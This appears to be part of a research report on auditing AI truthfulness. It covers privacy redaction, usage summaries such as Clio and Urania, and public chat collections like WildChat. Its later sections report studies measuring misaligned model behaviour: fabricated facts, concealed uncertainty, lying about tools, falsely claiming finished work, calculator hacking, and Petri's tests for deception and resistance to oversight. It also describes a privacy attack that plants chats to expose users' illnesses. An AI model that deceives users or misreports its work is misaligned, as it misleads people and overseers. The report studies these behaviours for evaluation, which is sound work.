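All these methods depend on software that finds the personal details. The software can miss some of them, which lowers its recall (the share of personal details it finds), or flag text that isn't personal, which lowers its precision (the share of flagged text that is personal). In the model card for its free detection tool, Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports a recall of 98% and a precision of 94% on a large synthetic benchmark. On a set of medical and legal questions, recall was 80% and precision was 41%. Further training on a tenth of that set's training examples raised both to 96%.

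The 41% partly reflects the set's definition of personal details, which covers only details about the person asking. Other people's names therefore counted as wrongly flagged, even though those people are often the subject of a factual question. An auditor who wants to keep these names needs a detector that can distinguish the user from the subject of the question, which is harder than finding names.

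Personal details that the removal misses mainly harm privacy. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested a common detection program on synthetic prompts, and it missed 12% of people's names, 26% of organizations' names and 80% of employee numbers. A missed name leaves the question intact for the audit, but *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) points out that a single one can defeat the protection. Providers therefore have a reason to choose settings that remove too much.

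The software can also distort comparisons between groups of users if it misses more personal details in some groups' questions than in others'. In one of OpenAI's synthetic tests, Privacy Filter found 96% of personal details in English and 72% in Turkish. Suppose those figures apply to the earlier example, and the model declines to answer whenever a name is missing. The measured falsehood rate would be 4.2% in English and 5.4% in Turkish, although the true rate is 9% in both. The model would seem less truthful in Turkish only because the software left names in more of the Turkish questions.

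Excessive removal is common when a word has two uses. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Jordan", which can be a person or a country. Dates and numbers cause similar problems. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, keeps dates by default because they carry meaning in documents such as contracts. An auditor could also keep dates in most factual questions, but a date of birth next to a postcode may identify someone.

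### Public figures

Many checkable questions about people concern public figures, whose names usually need no protection. A perfect detector would leave Darwin's name in a question about him and remove only the name of the user who asked it. But OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter sometimes removes public entities and places when the context is ambiguous. The company has trained an internal version that distinguishes private from public information, for example a home address from an official state residence.

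Even a well-trained detector will have trouble with people who are only slightly public, such as a dentist with a website or a candidate for a school board. The person's name may be on a public page, but the question may reveal something private, such as that the user suspects the dentist of malpractice. Wherever the provider sets the threshold for who counts as public, questions about such people are more likely to have names removed than questions about presidents. If models make more mistakes about little-known people, the remaining questions will be too easy.

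Some questions about famous people can still be answered after redaction because the rest of the wording identifies them. *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023) includes a passage that masks Abraham Lincoln's name but still describes the 16th president of the United States, assassinated in 1865, so a model could easily answer questions about him. Obscure people's names are harder to recover from a description, so the questions that stay answerable again tend to be about the famous. A distinctive description can also identify a private person, in which case the auditor can still use the question but the redaction has failed.

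### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to replace each name with that of a real person who is about as well known. Jenner might replace Darwin, and a local councillor might be replaced by another with a similar amount of news coverage. Someone must then choose a town that fits the new person and research the new correct answer, which takes far more work than inserting a random name. In a longer conversation, the auditor must also change the old model's earlier answers. For example, changing only the name in "Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*" creates a false statement about Jenner, which the new model may repeat or correct. Questions about people with similar coverage may still differ in difficulty, so the auditor should check the substitutes against some original questions.

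The provider can avoid these changes by having the model answer the original questions and grading the answers inside its own systems, before any redaction. It then needs to share only the verdicts and totals. In the earlier example, this would give the correct 9%, as long as the grader made no mistakes. However, outside auditors can't reread the answers to look for such mistakes unless they work inside the provider's systems. A grader that looks up names on the web may also reveal them to the search company. Publishing only totals by topic, as some providers do to protect privacy, gives an auditor no questions to test.

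A third remedy is to measure the distortion on queries from users who have agreed to let auditors see the original wording. The auditor gives the model each query in both its original and de-identified forms and compares the falsehood rates. In the example where the model always declines, the rates would be 9% and 4%, a drop of 5 percentage points. With 2,000 queries, the margin of error would be about one point either way, assuming the model gives the same answer both times when de-identification leaves a query unchanged.

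The people who agree may ask different questions from everyone else. Suppose names matter in only 10% of their queries, compared with 20% in the full sample. De-identification would then lower their falsehood rate by 2.5 points, and adding 2.5 to the full sample's 4% would give 6.5%, well short of 9%. The auditor can get a better estimate by using the consenting users only to measure the falsehood rate on named queries, which is 25%. Redaction marks show that named queries make up 20% of the full sample, so they add 5 points to the 4%, for a total of 9%. This works only if the consenting users' named queries are as hard as other people's and the marks identify the right queries. People with the most sensitive questions may well refuse, so the auditor should report on the certificate how many users agreed.

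The provider must make this comparison before it deletes the original queries. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) shows why this is hard to do later. The researchers wanted to measure how often software had wrongly redacted text in tutoring transcripts, but privacy rules barred them from seeing the originals. Instead, they had a language model judge from the context whether each removed item had been personal, then checked its judgments by hand. This method can reveal obvious mistakes, such as a redacted number in a math problem, but it can't show how a model would have answered the original question.

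## Using privacy-protecting usage summaries to set question shares

A provider can keep users' questions private and publish only the kinds of requests people make and how common each kind is, which avoids having to alter the questions. An auditor can use this summary to decide how many questions of each kind to include in a test. The best-documented system for producing these summaries is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights.

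### From chats to groups

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small language model reads each chat and describes the request in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close together.
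3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group, along with similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks each summary for private information and removes the group if it finds any.

For example, the earlier question about the year of Charles Darwin's birth might become "The user asked when a scientist was born" and might fall into a group titled "Answer questions about historical figures". The auditor would see the summary and the group's title and share of conversations, but wouldn't learn that the question was about Darwin, how the user worded it or what came earlier in the chat.

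These steps remove most private information. In a test on 5,000 chats, a grading model found some in about 10% of the original chats, 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the group summaries. The process cost about $49 per 100,000 chats in 2024, so a provider could afford to repeat it every month.

To check the shares, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known subjects, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject. If 6% of chats are in the wrong category, at most six in every hundred audit questions will be assigned to the wrong category. With falsehood rates between 2% and 30%, as in the earlier example, that could change an audit's result by at most 1.7 percentage points, and usually by much less because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. But real chats are probably harder to sort than ones written to fit a category.

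### Shares as targets

Suppose a usage summary gives the shares in the second column below, and the auditor has a separate collection of questions with a different mix.

| Kind of question | Share of use | Share of collection | Falsehood rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday practical | 50% | 20% | 2% | 2.5 |
| History and science | 30% | 30% | 5% | 1 |
| Health | 20% | 50% | 12% | 0.4 |

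Testing the whole collection without weights would give a falsehood rate of 7.9%. The auditor can instead pick 500 practical questions, 300 on history and science, and 200 on health, or keep the whole collection and apply the weights. Either way the result is 4.9%, which is correct if, within each kind, the collection's questions are as hard as the real ones.

Anthropic already uses Clio in a similar way. An Anthropic employee, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, explains that the company looked at the topics of users' chats, then hired people to produce new data on those topics. Anthropic also used Clio's groups to create 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to a web page of notes also titled *Clio*. These cases show that groups can guide the choice of test material, but not that the material matched real use in difficulty.

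In their current form, the published shares do not suit a truthfulness audit well. The ten largest categories in Anthropic's 2024 figures, led by web and mobile app development at 10.4%, add up to 61% of conversations. An auditor with only that list would have no target for the other 39%. The figures also count conversations, while an audit needs the shares of checkable questions, and a category full of coding requests may contain few of those. The system also assigns each conversation to a single group, although Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

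A provider could fix much of this by having the model answer multiple-choice questions about each chat, such as "Does the user ask for a fact that someone could check?" Anthropic recommends fixed categories over open-ended groups for measuring how common something is, because open-ended grouping produces different groups when run twice on the same chats. The results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Without a "none of these" option, for instance, the model will force every chat into a category.

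Such mistakes are hard to catch from outside. In a 2026 pilot program, Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies of Claude conversations but showed them only categories and percentages. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. An auditor who writes categories for a provider should expect the same problem and ask the provider's staff to check a sample by hand.

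### Difficulty within a group

Clio groups chats by what people ask for, so one group can contain questions with very different error rates. Suppose half the questions in a group about medicines concern common painkillers, where 1% of answers are false, and half concern interactions between rarer drugs, where 15% are false. The group's falsehood rate is 8%, but an auditor who reads only its title might choose mostly painkiller questions and find a rate close to 1%.

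The ban on proper nouns makes this mistake more likely. A question about Darwin and a harder one about a little-known botanist could get the same description. A provider could sort questions by how obscure their subjects are before removing the names, and publish the share at each level. But Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures cover only descriptions of a chat's topic, so a provider would have to test separately whether a model can judge difficulty.

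Finer categories also leave more groups below the minimum size. If a provider divides conversations into 20 topics, three levels of difficulty and 15 languages, it has 900 combinations. A sample of 250,000 conversations would average about 280 per combination, but many combinations, such as hard legal questions in Georgian, would hold only a handful.

### When rare topics disappear

Suppose that groups too small to publish hold 15% of use and that the model answers 20% of their questions falsely, compared with 5% of all others. The true rate is

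85% × 5% + 15% × 20% = 4.25% + 3% = 7.25%

Suppose a test based on the published groups finds that the model gets 5% of questions wrong. If the provider also publishes the share of questions missing from those groups, 15%, the auditor can work out that the true error rate is between 4.25%, if the model gets none of the missing questions wrong, and 19.25%, if it gets all of them wrong.

Losing the small groups also distorts the shares of larger topics. Health questions may be spread over hundreds of uncommon diseases, while many coding requests resemble one another. Suppose health makes up 10 of every 100 questions, and the summary leaves out 4 of those 10 and 11 of the other 90 because they are in small groups. Health's share of the remaining questions is then 6 out of 85, or about 7%. An auditor using that share would ask too few health questions and would also miss the ones about uncommon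 diseases.

How much usage the summaries omit depends on the minimum group size and on how finely the system divides the chats. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted recognizable strings, such as fake email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the group summaries quoted users' text, 50 of the 52 groups that contained planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum of 25 conversations per group, combined with software that deleted such strings, stopped every leak Mehta measured but cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups held about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably about 7% of the conversations.

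Some rare topics end up inside larger groups instead of disappearing. The grouping software assigns each chat to the nearest group, so a question about a rare kidney disease may join a large group on common illnesses. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish. These chats still count toward the shares, but an auditor reading the group's title may see no reason to ask about the rare disease.

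### The risk of publishing finer groups

Research on Clio's defenses suggests that publishing smaller groups, the obvious remedy, would be risky. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and gave it public chats mixed with invented medical ones. They showed that someone who knew a few facts about a person and could add chats to the data could sometimes learn that person's illness from the published summaries. The model meant to catch private details missed major leaks. The attack worked less often on larger collections, but with 100,000 chats and Claude models it still revealed the illness in 2% of test cases.

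Annamalai and colleagues didn't attack Anthropic's live system, and Anthropic disputes that the danger is practical. Before Anthropic released data from its 2026 pilot, it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they failed. Anthropic also argues that an outsider wouldn't know when the company was sampling or what the researchers were asking, and that few planted chats would end up in a random sample of so much traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people close to them, may know a study's design. In its analysis, Anthropic treats outsiders who plant chats and malicious researchers as separate threats.

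Anthropic's argument is reasonable for broad groups drawn from very large samples, but weaker for the groups that an auditor most wants to add. A summary of a small group draws on fewer people's chats, and the topics left out are likely to include rare illnesses and unusual legal problems, where a leak would do the most harm. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, after the Imperial researchers traced one group to a popular open-source tool. This would make future summaries safer but remove more of the rare topics.

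### Differential privacy and Urania

Clio's protections are heuristic, meaning they work well in tests but come with no proof that they'll withstand a new attack. Differential privacy provides such a proof. An analysis is differentially private if every possible result is almost equally likely with or without any particular conversation in the data, so nobody can tell much from the result about whether that conversation was included. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise, for example by publishing a count of 412 as 413 or 410.

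For any two collections of chats, x and x′, that differ by one conversation, and for any set of possible results, the definition requires that

probability with x ≤ e^ε × probability with x′ + δ

Here e is about 2.718, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If a result has a 10% chance without someone's chat, adding the chat can raise that to at most about 11% when ε is 0.1 and 27% when ε is 1, ignoring δ. When ε is 17, a result with a one-in-a-million chance could become certain, so the guarantee gives very little protection.

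*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system from researchers at Google, applies this idea to usage summaries. It adds noise when it forms groups of chats and when it counts the chats in each group, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system tallies the keywords in each group, adds noise again, and gives only the most common ones to the model that writes the summary. Because that model is never given the chats, it can't repeat private details from them.

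Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared the topics it found with those from a simplified version of Clio. The table gives the sum of the ε values for all of Urania's steps.

| Level of privacy | Total ε | Share of topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
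| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the lowest level of privacy to 300 at the highest. Even the setting Liu and colleagues call high privacy is weak by the formula, since e⁵ is about 148. They can't tell which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the private grouping method may systematically exclude certain kinds of conversation. If the model handles those conversations worst, an audit would have the same bias as in the 7.25% example.

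Language models that compared individual summaries rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because keywords make the descriptions shorter and more focused. This should not reassure an auditor much, because a clear summary of a common topic can be rated better even if rare topics are missing. Both systems' summaries also averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

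Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness in thirty chats has much weaker protection than someone who mentions it once.

### Counting topics from a fixed list

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private grouping step. A provider could avoid that step by setting the list of topics in advance and adding noise only to the counts. If each conversation belongs to one topic and ε is 1, standard noise would keep each count within about three of the true number 95% of the time. In a sample of a million conversations, a topic with only 200 would still appear as roughly 197 to 203.

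*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) presents a system of this kind. Each text can count toward up to three topics, with a total weight of at most one. The system sums the weights for each topic, adds noise, and publishes the ten largest topics with their noisy totals. A language model then writes a report from those ten, and a program checks that every number and comparison in the report matches the published totals.

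Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints, beauty product reviews and restaurant reviews, so its performance on chatbot traffic is unknown. When the system added noise to the whole list before choosing ten topics, it kept most of the weight of the true top ten. A model rated how faithfully the reports described the published totals on a five-point scale. The system's reports scored 4.7 to 5.0, and those from a version of Urania that Razeghi built scored 3.7 to 4.0. These scores come from only three reports per collection, and they don't measure how well the totals matched the original texts. Plain noisy counts of preset categories scored 5.0 on all three collections.

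Rare topics are still missing from the output. When Razeghi planted a topic in a few of the complaints and reviews, it seldom made the top ten. The provider can avoid this loss by publishing the whole list, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee once the system has added noise to every topic's total.

Protecting everything a person has written is harder. Razeghi's system does this by capping each user's total weight, at one in the main experiments. In the earlier example of 100 chatbot users, the ten heavy users ask 85% of the questions, but this cap would give them only 10% of the weight. The shares would then suit an audit of the average user's experience, not one that counts every question equally. Raising the cap to fifty would restore the heavy users' full weight but also make the noise fifty times larger. A topic with 200 questions could then be off by about 150 in either direction,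 while one with 10,000 would be off by at most 1.5%.

### Detail or a guarantee

Clio's advantage is that it finds uses nobody thought to look for and describes them in enough detail for someone to write test questions. No one has shown a leak from the live system, and Urania needs such a high ε to keep comparable detail that it guarantees little privacy. The advantage of a formal guarantee is that a low ε limits what any future attacker can learn from the published figures. This matters because a provider can't take back what it has published, and a summary that withstands two weeks of attacks in 2026 may not withstand a better model in 2028.

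The formal approach is better for setting question shares because an auditor mainly needs accurate counts, and noise barely affects the counts of common topics. Detail matters more for deciding which topics to count. Topic names taken from private chats might themselves reveal something, so Razeghi requires a list drawn from public or separate data. Such a list will miss some uses that appear only in private traffic, so the provider should include a category for everything else and publish its size. If that category holds 15% of use, the auditor can state on the certificate that the test leaves out that share.

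## Public chatbot conversations as a substitute for private traffic

A usage summary can show an auditor how many questions of each kind to ask, but it contains no questions. If the provider won't share its logs, the auditor can take questions from a proxy corpus, a public collection of chatbot conversations that stands in for private traffic. These collections contain real requests in people's own words, often spread over several messages. But the people aren't a random sample of a product's users, so each collection mostly represents the kind of people its collection method attracted.

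### Who is in each collection

The best-known public substitute for private chatbot traffic is WildChat, a collection of conversations whose users agreed to make them public in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered this access through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The first release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. The offer probably appealed most to people who already knew Hugging Face or wanted free GPT-4 access. Because the conversations would be public, users also had good reason to ask embarrassing questions elsewhere.

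LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 models on a demonstration page and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Potts and Sudhof (2026) point out in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that comparison sites generally put visitors in the role of evaluators, which changes how they use the chatbot. A visitor may ask a riddle, or a question whose answer they already know, to see which model gets it right.

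For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a tab to Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Visitors typed a question, read two unlabeled answers side by side and could vote for one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the tab drew 24,069 conversations from 11,650 people in 136 countries. Because visitors knew the models could search, they asked for current facts and help with decisions more often than visitors to the main site did.

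Two other collections contain conversations that users chose to make public. ShareGPT came from a browser extension for posting ChatGPT conversations. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched the Internet Archive's copies of web pages for shared links to conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. Most of these people probably weren't thinking of an audience while they typed, which is an advantage over WildChat. But people tend to share a conversation because it contains something worth showing, such as a clever answer or an absurd mistake. They also seem to share the more presentable ones. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with about 6% in WildChat.

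Researchers can also ask people for conversations they have already had. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes InVivoGPT, a collection made by paying 300 people to request their full ChatGPT histories under the EU's data protection law and donate them. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on smaller donations from a survey by Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in which about 1,000 people from a range of socioeconomic backgrounds each gave up to ten prompts they had sent to their preferred chatbot. The survey may reach poorer users whom the other collections miss, but the donors picked the prompts and could leave out anything private.

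| Collection | People | Conversations | Exchanges per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | 2.6 million, counted by internet address | 4.7 million | 1.7 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 210,000 | 1 million | 2.0 |
| ShareGPT | Unknown | 94,000 | 3.5 |
| ShareChat | Unknown | 143,000 | 4.6 |
| Search Arena | 11,650 | 24,000 | Mostly 1 |
| InVivoGPT | 300 | 138,000 | 6.0 |
| Socioeconomic survey | About 1,000 | 6,482 separate prompts | Not applicable |

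### WildChat beside Bing Copilot's logs

Hicke and Tomlinson also compared their Bing Copilot logs with WildChat. The table shows what light users (those active on ten days or fewer) discussed on each service.

| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Business and finance | 9.2% | 6.4% |
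| Health | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Law and politics | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The total variation distance D, the share of conversations that would have to change topic for the two topic mixes to match, is a large 0.32 across all thirty topics in the study. But a truthfulness audit leaves out most stories and code, and without creative writing and programming, D falls to 0.19. If falsehood rates on the remaining topics differed by at most nine points, as the rates of unsupported claims did in AI Overviews, the wrong topic mix could move the result by at most about 1.7 points. Reweighting by topic would remove this error if WildChat's questions on each topic were as hard as Copilot's.

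Public chatbot conversations may not represent private traffic well, because WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its typical ones. On a scale where 0 means identical mixes of topics, WildChat was 0.28 away from Copilot's light users and 0.19 from its heaviest. A few enthusiasts also account for much of WildChat's material. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) that more than a third of the roughly 500,000 English conversations in the first release involve fiction. Heavy users dominate that third, including one person who reworked the same story about a time-traveling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

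WildChat also underrepresents the simplest factual questions. Over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, lookups fell from 32% to 17% of WildChat conversations, but they still made up about half of Bing Copilot conversations at the end. If models seldom get such questions wrong, an audit that samples WildChat will overstate the falsehood rate. The gap between WildChat and ChatGPT may be smaller, however, because Bing Copilot was attached to a search engine and probably attracted lookups that people wouldn't bring to ChatGPT.

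WildChat-4.8M has a more basic fault in its later part, where the number of conversations per day shows huge spikes after September 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson traced these spikes to what looks like software repeatedly sending the same instructions with new text attached. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. By that rule, templates make up 39% of the collection. The most common one, which told the model to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group, accounts for about 6% of the collection. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would expect about the same proportions.

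Hicke and Tomlinson excluded most templated conversations by using only conversations from before September 2024, but this makes an already old dataset even older. An auditor could instead delete the templated conversations and keep the other recent ones. This would miss templates shorter than 500 characters, so someone should still read a few hundred of the remaining prompts before the audit begins.

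### Complete histories from donors

WildChat contains few long-term users. About 95% of its users, counted by IP address, had only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues required their own donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and only 837 of WildChat's millions of users met the same standard. They compared a random sample of 300 of those users with their 300 donors.

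| | WildChat's heavy users | InVivoGPT's donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

The two groups started about as many conversations, but the donors kept theirs going much longer and returned to them hours or days later. This affects audits that sample messages, because about 60% of users' messages in WildChat as a whole open a conversation, compared with 17% in InVivoGPT. If a chatbot gave false replies to 3% of first messages and 6% of later ones, as in the earlier example, its falsehood rate would be 4.2% on WildChat's mix and 5.5% on InVivoGPT's. The figure for all ChatGPT users may lie between these, because the donors are heavy users by design.

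Karnam and colleagues also argue that WildChat has an observer effect, meaning that people behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. The people who donated chats to their study had written most of their messages before being asked to share them, and 35% of the donated conversations contain personal details. Health is the largest topic in these conversations at 10.1%, about twice its share among WildChat's light users. This difference is consistent with an observer effect but doesn't prove one, because the two studies sorted topics differently and examined different kinds of users.

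Using donated chat histories avoids the observer effect but introduces other kinds of selection. The researchers recruited donors through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of the 300 donors, 61% were men, four were 65 or older, and all lived in the United States, Germany, Italy, France or Spain. People with the most sensitive histories could decline to donate them.

An auditor can't use InVivoGPT because Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the data and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. But the method is easy to repeat. They paid each person $2 for a survey and $5 for the conversations, which comes to $2,100 for 300 people before fees. Because the histories are complete, an auditor could calculate both the falsehood rate per question and the average user's rate. The precision depends mainly on the number of donors. If falsehood rates varied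 between donors with a standard deviation of five points, 300 donors would give the average user's rate to within about 0.6 points, and more messages from the same people would hardly help.

### How many of the questions ask for facts

Ceron and colleagues labeled samples from WildChat, ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the socioeconomic survey by hand to find out how many requests seek information. They trained classifiers on the labels and used them to sort more than 1.8 million English queries. On average, 40% of the queries sought information, with shares of 42% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 74% in the survey. In WildChat, 56% of queries asked the model to write or rework text.

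The 40% figure must mainly reflect the largest collections. Three of the four had a share of 42% or more, so a plain average of the four shares could be 40% only if almost nobody in WildChat wanted information. The 40% figure is therefore a poor estimate for chatbot users in general, and the choice of collection can determine whether a model passes an audit. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of information-seeking queries and makes no factual errors on anything else. Its falsehood rate over all answers would be 2.1% with LMSYS-Chat-1M's mix and 3.7% with the survey's, so it would pass a 3% limit with the first mix and fail with the second. Counting only answers to information-seeking queries gives 5% in both cases.

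About 60% of the information-seeking queries went beyond simple facts. Ceron and colleagues call a query factoid if a single verifiable source could answer it, as with "When was the first child labor law passed?" They call it analytical if the answer needs comparison, advice or judgment, as in asking whether harsh policing works better than harm reduction. Among the 3,077 queries they labeled by hand, 78% of those about moral values and religion were analytical, compared with 38% of those about law.

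Search Arena contains a similar mix, although its visitors came to try models that search. Users asked for a simple fact in only 19.3% of prompts. These prompts averaged 17 words, about the same as SimpleQA's questions, while the others averaged 67. SimpleQA therefore resembles real lookups in length, but lookups are a small part of what people ask.

Ceron and colleagues used public queries to test the truthfulness of three current models. Fact-checking software split the models' answers into claims and looked for evidence on the web. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.85 and 0.92. Access to web search clearly helped only one, a small version of Gemini 3.1, which rose from 0.87 to 0.92. But the researchers checked only answers to factoid queries, so the test gives no falsehood rate for analytical queries, which are the majority. Answers to those queries can also contain many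 checkable claims, and a comparison of two pension plans may contain a dozen.

### OpenAI's validation against real traffic

Matching the mix of topics in private traffic is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proxy corpus to predict a model's errors well. Only a provider can directly check how well a corpus predicts them. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to every conversation, as in deployment simulation. They then compared the rates of misbehavior in these answers with the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic.

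The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. For most categories of misbehavior, the WildChat estimate was within a factor of three of the real rate. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but it is a wide margin for a certificate. If the estimated rate were 2%, an error of 2.44 in either direction would put the real rate at 0.8% or 4.9%, while an error of 1.75 would put it at 1.1% or 3.5%. Some estimates would be further off, because these errors are averages.

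The same factors may not apply to falsehood rates. Williams and colleagues tracked behavior that occurs in a few to a few hundred of every 100,000 answers, and a small group of unusual users can double a rate that low. False answers are more common and occur across many kinds of questions, so their rate may vary less between collections. This can't be tested with the study's data, because its category for fabricated facts excludes honest mistakes.

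Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a wider version of the test that adds two models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so their figures differ from the paper's. Across the five models, 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat estimates had much larger errors for six categories that they associate with agents. These include the categories closest to truthfulness, such as fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty (presenting uncertain information as certain), lying about tools, and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. An auditor who relied on the average error for all categories would therefore be too confident in a WildChat estimate of how often a model misleads people. But a category in this group won't necessarily have a large error.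 GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking, for example, was about the same on WildChat as in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the large errors to gaps in WildChat. About 67% of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. ChatGPT's users now ask it to search the web and carry out tasks in several steps, but a model answering a greeting has little chance to misreport a search.

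Another obstacle for outside auditors is that companies generally don't show them a model's chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories (those that involve misleading behavior, not banned content) rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled. That category depends on whether the model was unsure, which the answer alone may not reveal. A truthfulness audit avoids this problem because a grader can check a claim against evidence without knowing what the model was thinking.

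### Correct rankings with wrong rates

A proxy corpus can rank models correctly and still give the wrong error rate for every one. Suppose three models give false answers to 1%, 2% and 4% of real questions, but to 3%, 6% and 12% of WildChat questions. A buyer who wants the most truthful model could safely use the WildChat results, but a certifier with a 5% limit would wrongly fail two of the models. A test that inflates every model's rate by the same factor preserves the ranking, so a correct ranking isn't evidence that the rates are correct.

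This limits what an auditor can conclude from the post's comparison of WildChat with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri generates artificial multi-turn conversations designed to draw out serious misbehavior, such as deception or resistance to human oversight. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned, without a fixed definition of the term. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

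Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and don't know which is right. Everyday chats may reflect a general tendency to behave well or badly that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high, which would make WildChat more informative than it looks. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, poor handling of uncertainty or too much willingness to comply. Both methods would then be measuring ordinary quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious misbehavior.

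The second explanation seems more likely, because ordinary improvement could produce much of the agreement. Both methods show similar trends over time, and any two tests on which newer models do better will rank old and new models in a similar order. The comparison also has weaknesses. The researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. Their judge, an OpenAI model, may favor other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only five of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

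Under either explanation, the agreement is not evidence about real use, because Petri's conversations are artificial. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat against real traffic and found that it correctly predicted the better of two models 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. They compared closely related models on one kind of misbehavior at a time, which is harder than ranking 11 varied models by an overall score. But a certifier needs to know about real use, and even WildChat's rankings are only moderately reliable for that.

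A provider could make WildChat's rates more useful by disclosing the real rate for one model. In the invented example, if the first model's disclosed rate was 1%, the auditor could divide the other models' WildChat rates by three. This works only if WildChat inflates every model's rate by the same factor. If it did, the models would also rank in the same order in WildChat as in real traffic within each category, apart from chance variation. In the post, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The factor therefore probably varies, and an auditor would need real rates for several models to find out by how much.

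### Old questions, one provider and training data

The answers in a proxy corpus become outdated more obviously than the questions. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message WildChat conversations and had four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the same prompts. Opus 4.6 judged that 41.7% of the original answers failed in some way, compared with under 10% of each newer model's. These failures include misunderstood requests as well as false statements. An auditor therefore has to generate new answers and grade all of them. Searching the old conversations for complaints would miss most failures anyway, because in a larger sample of 100,000, users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of the failures.

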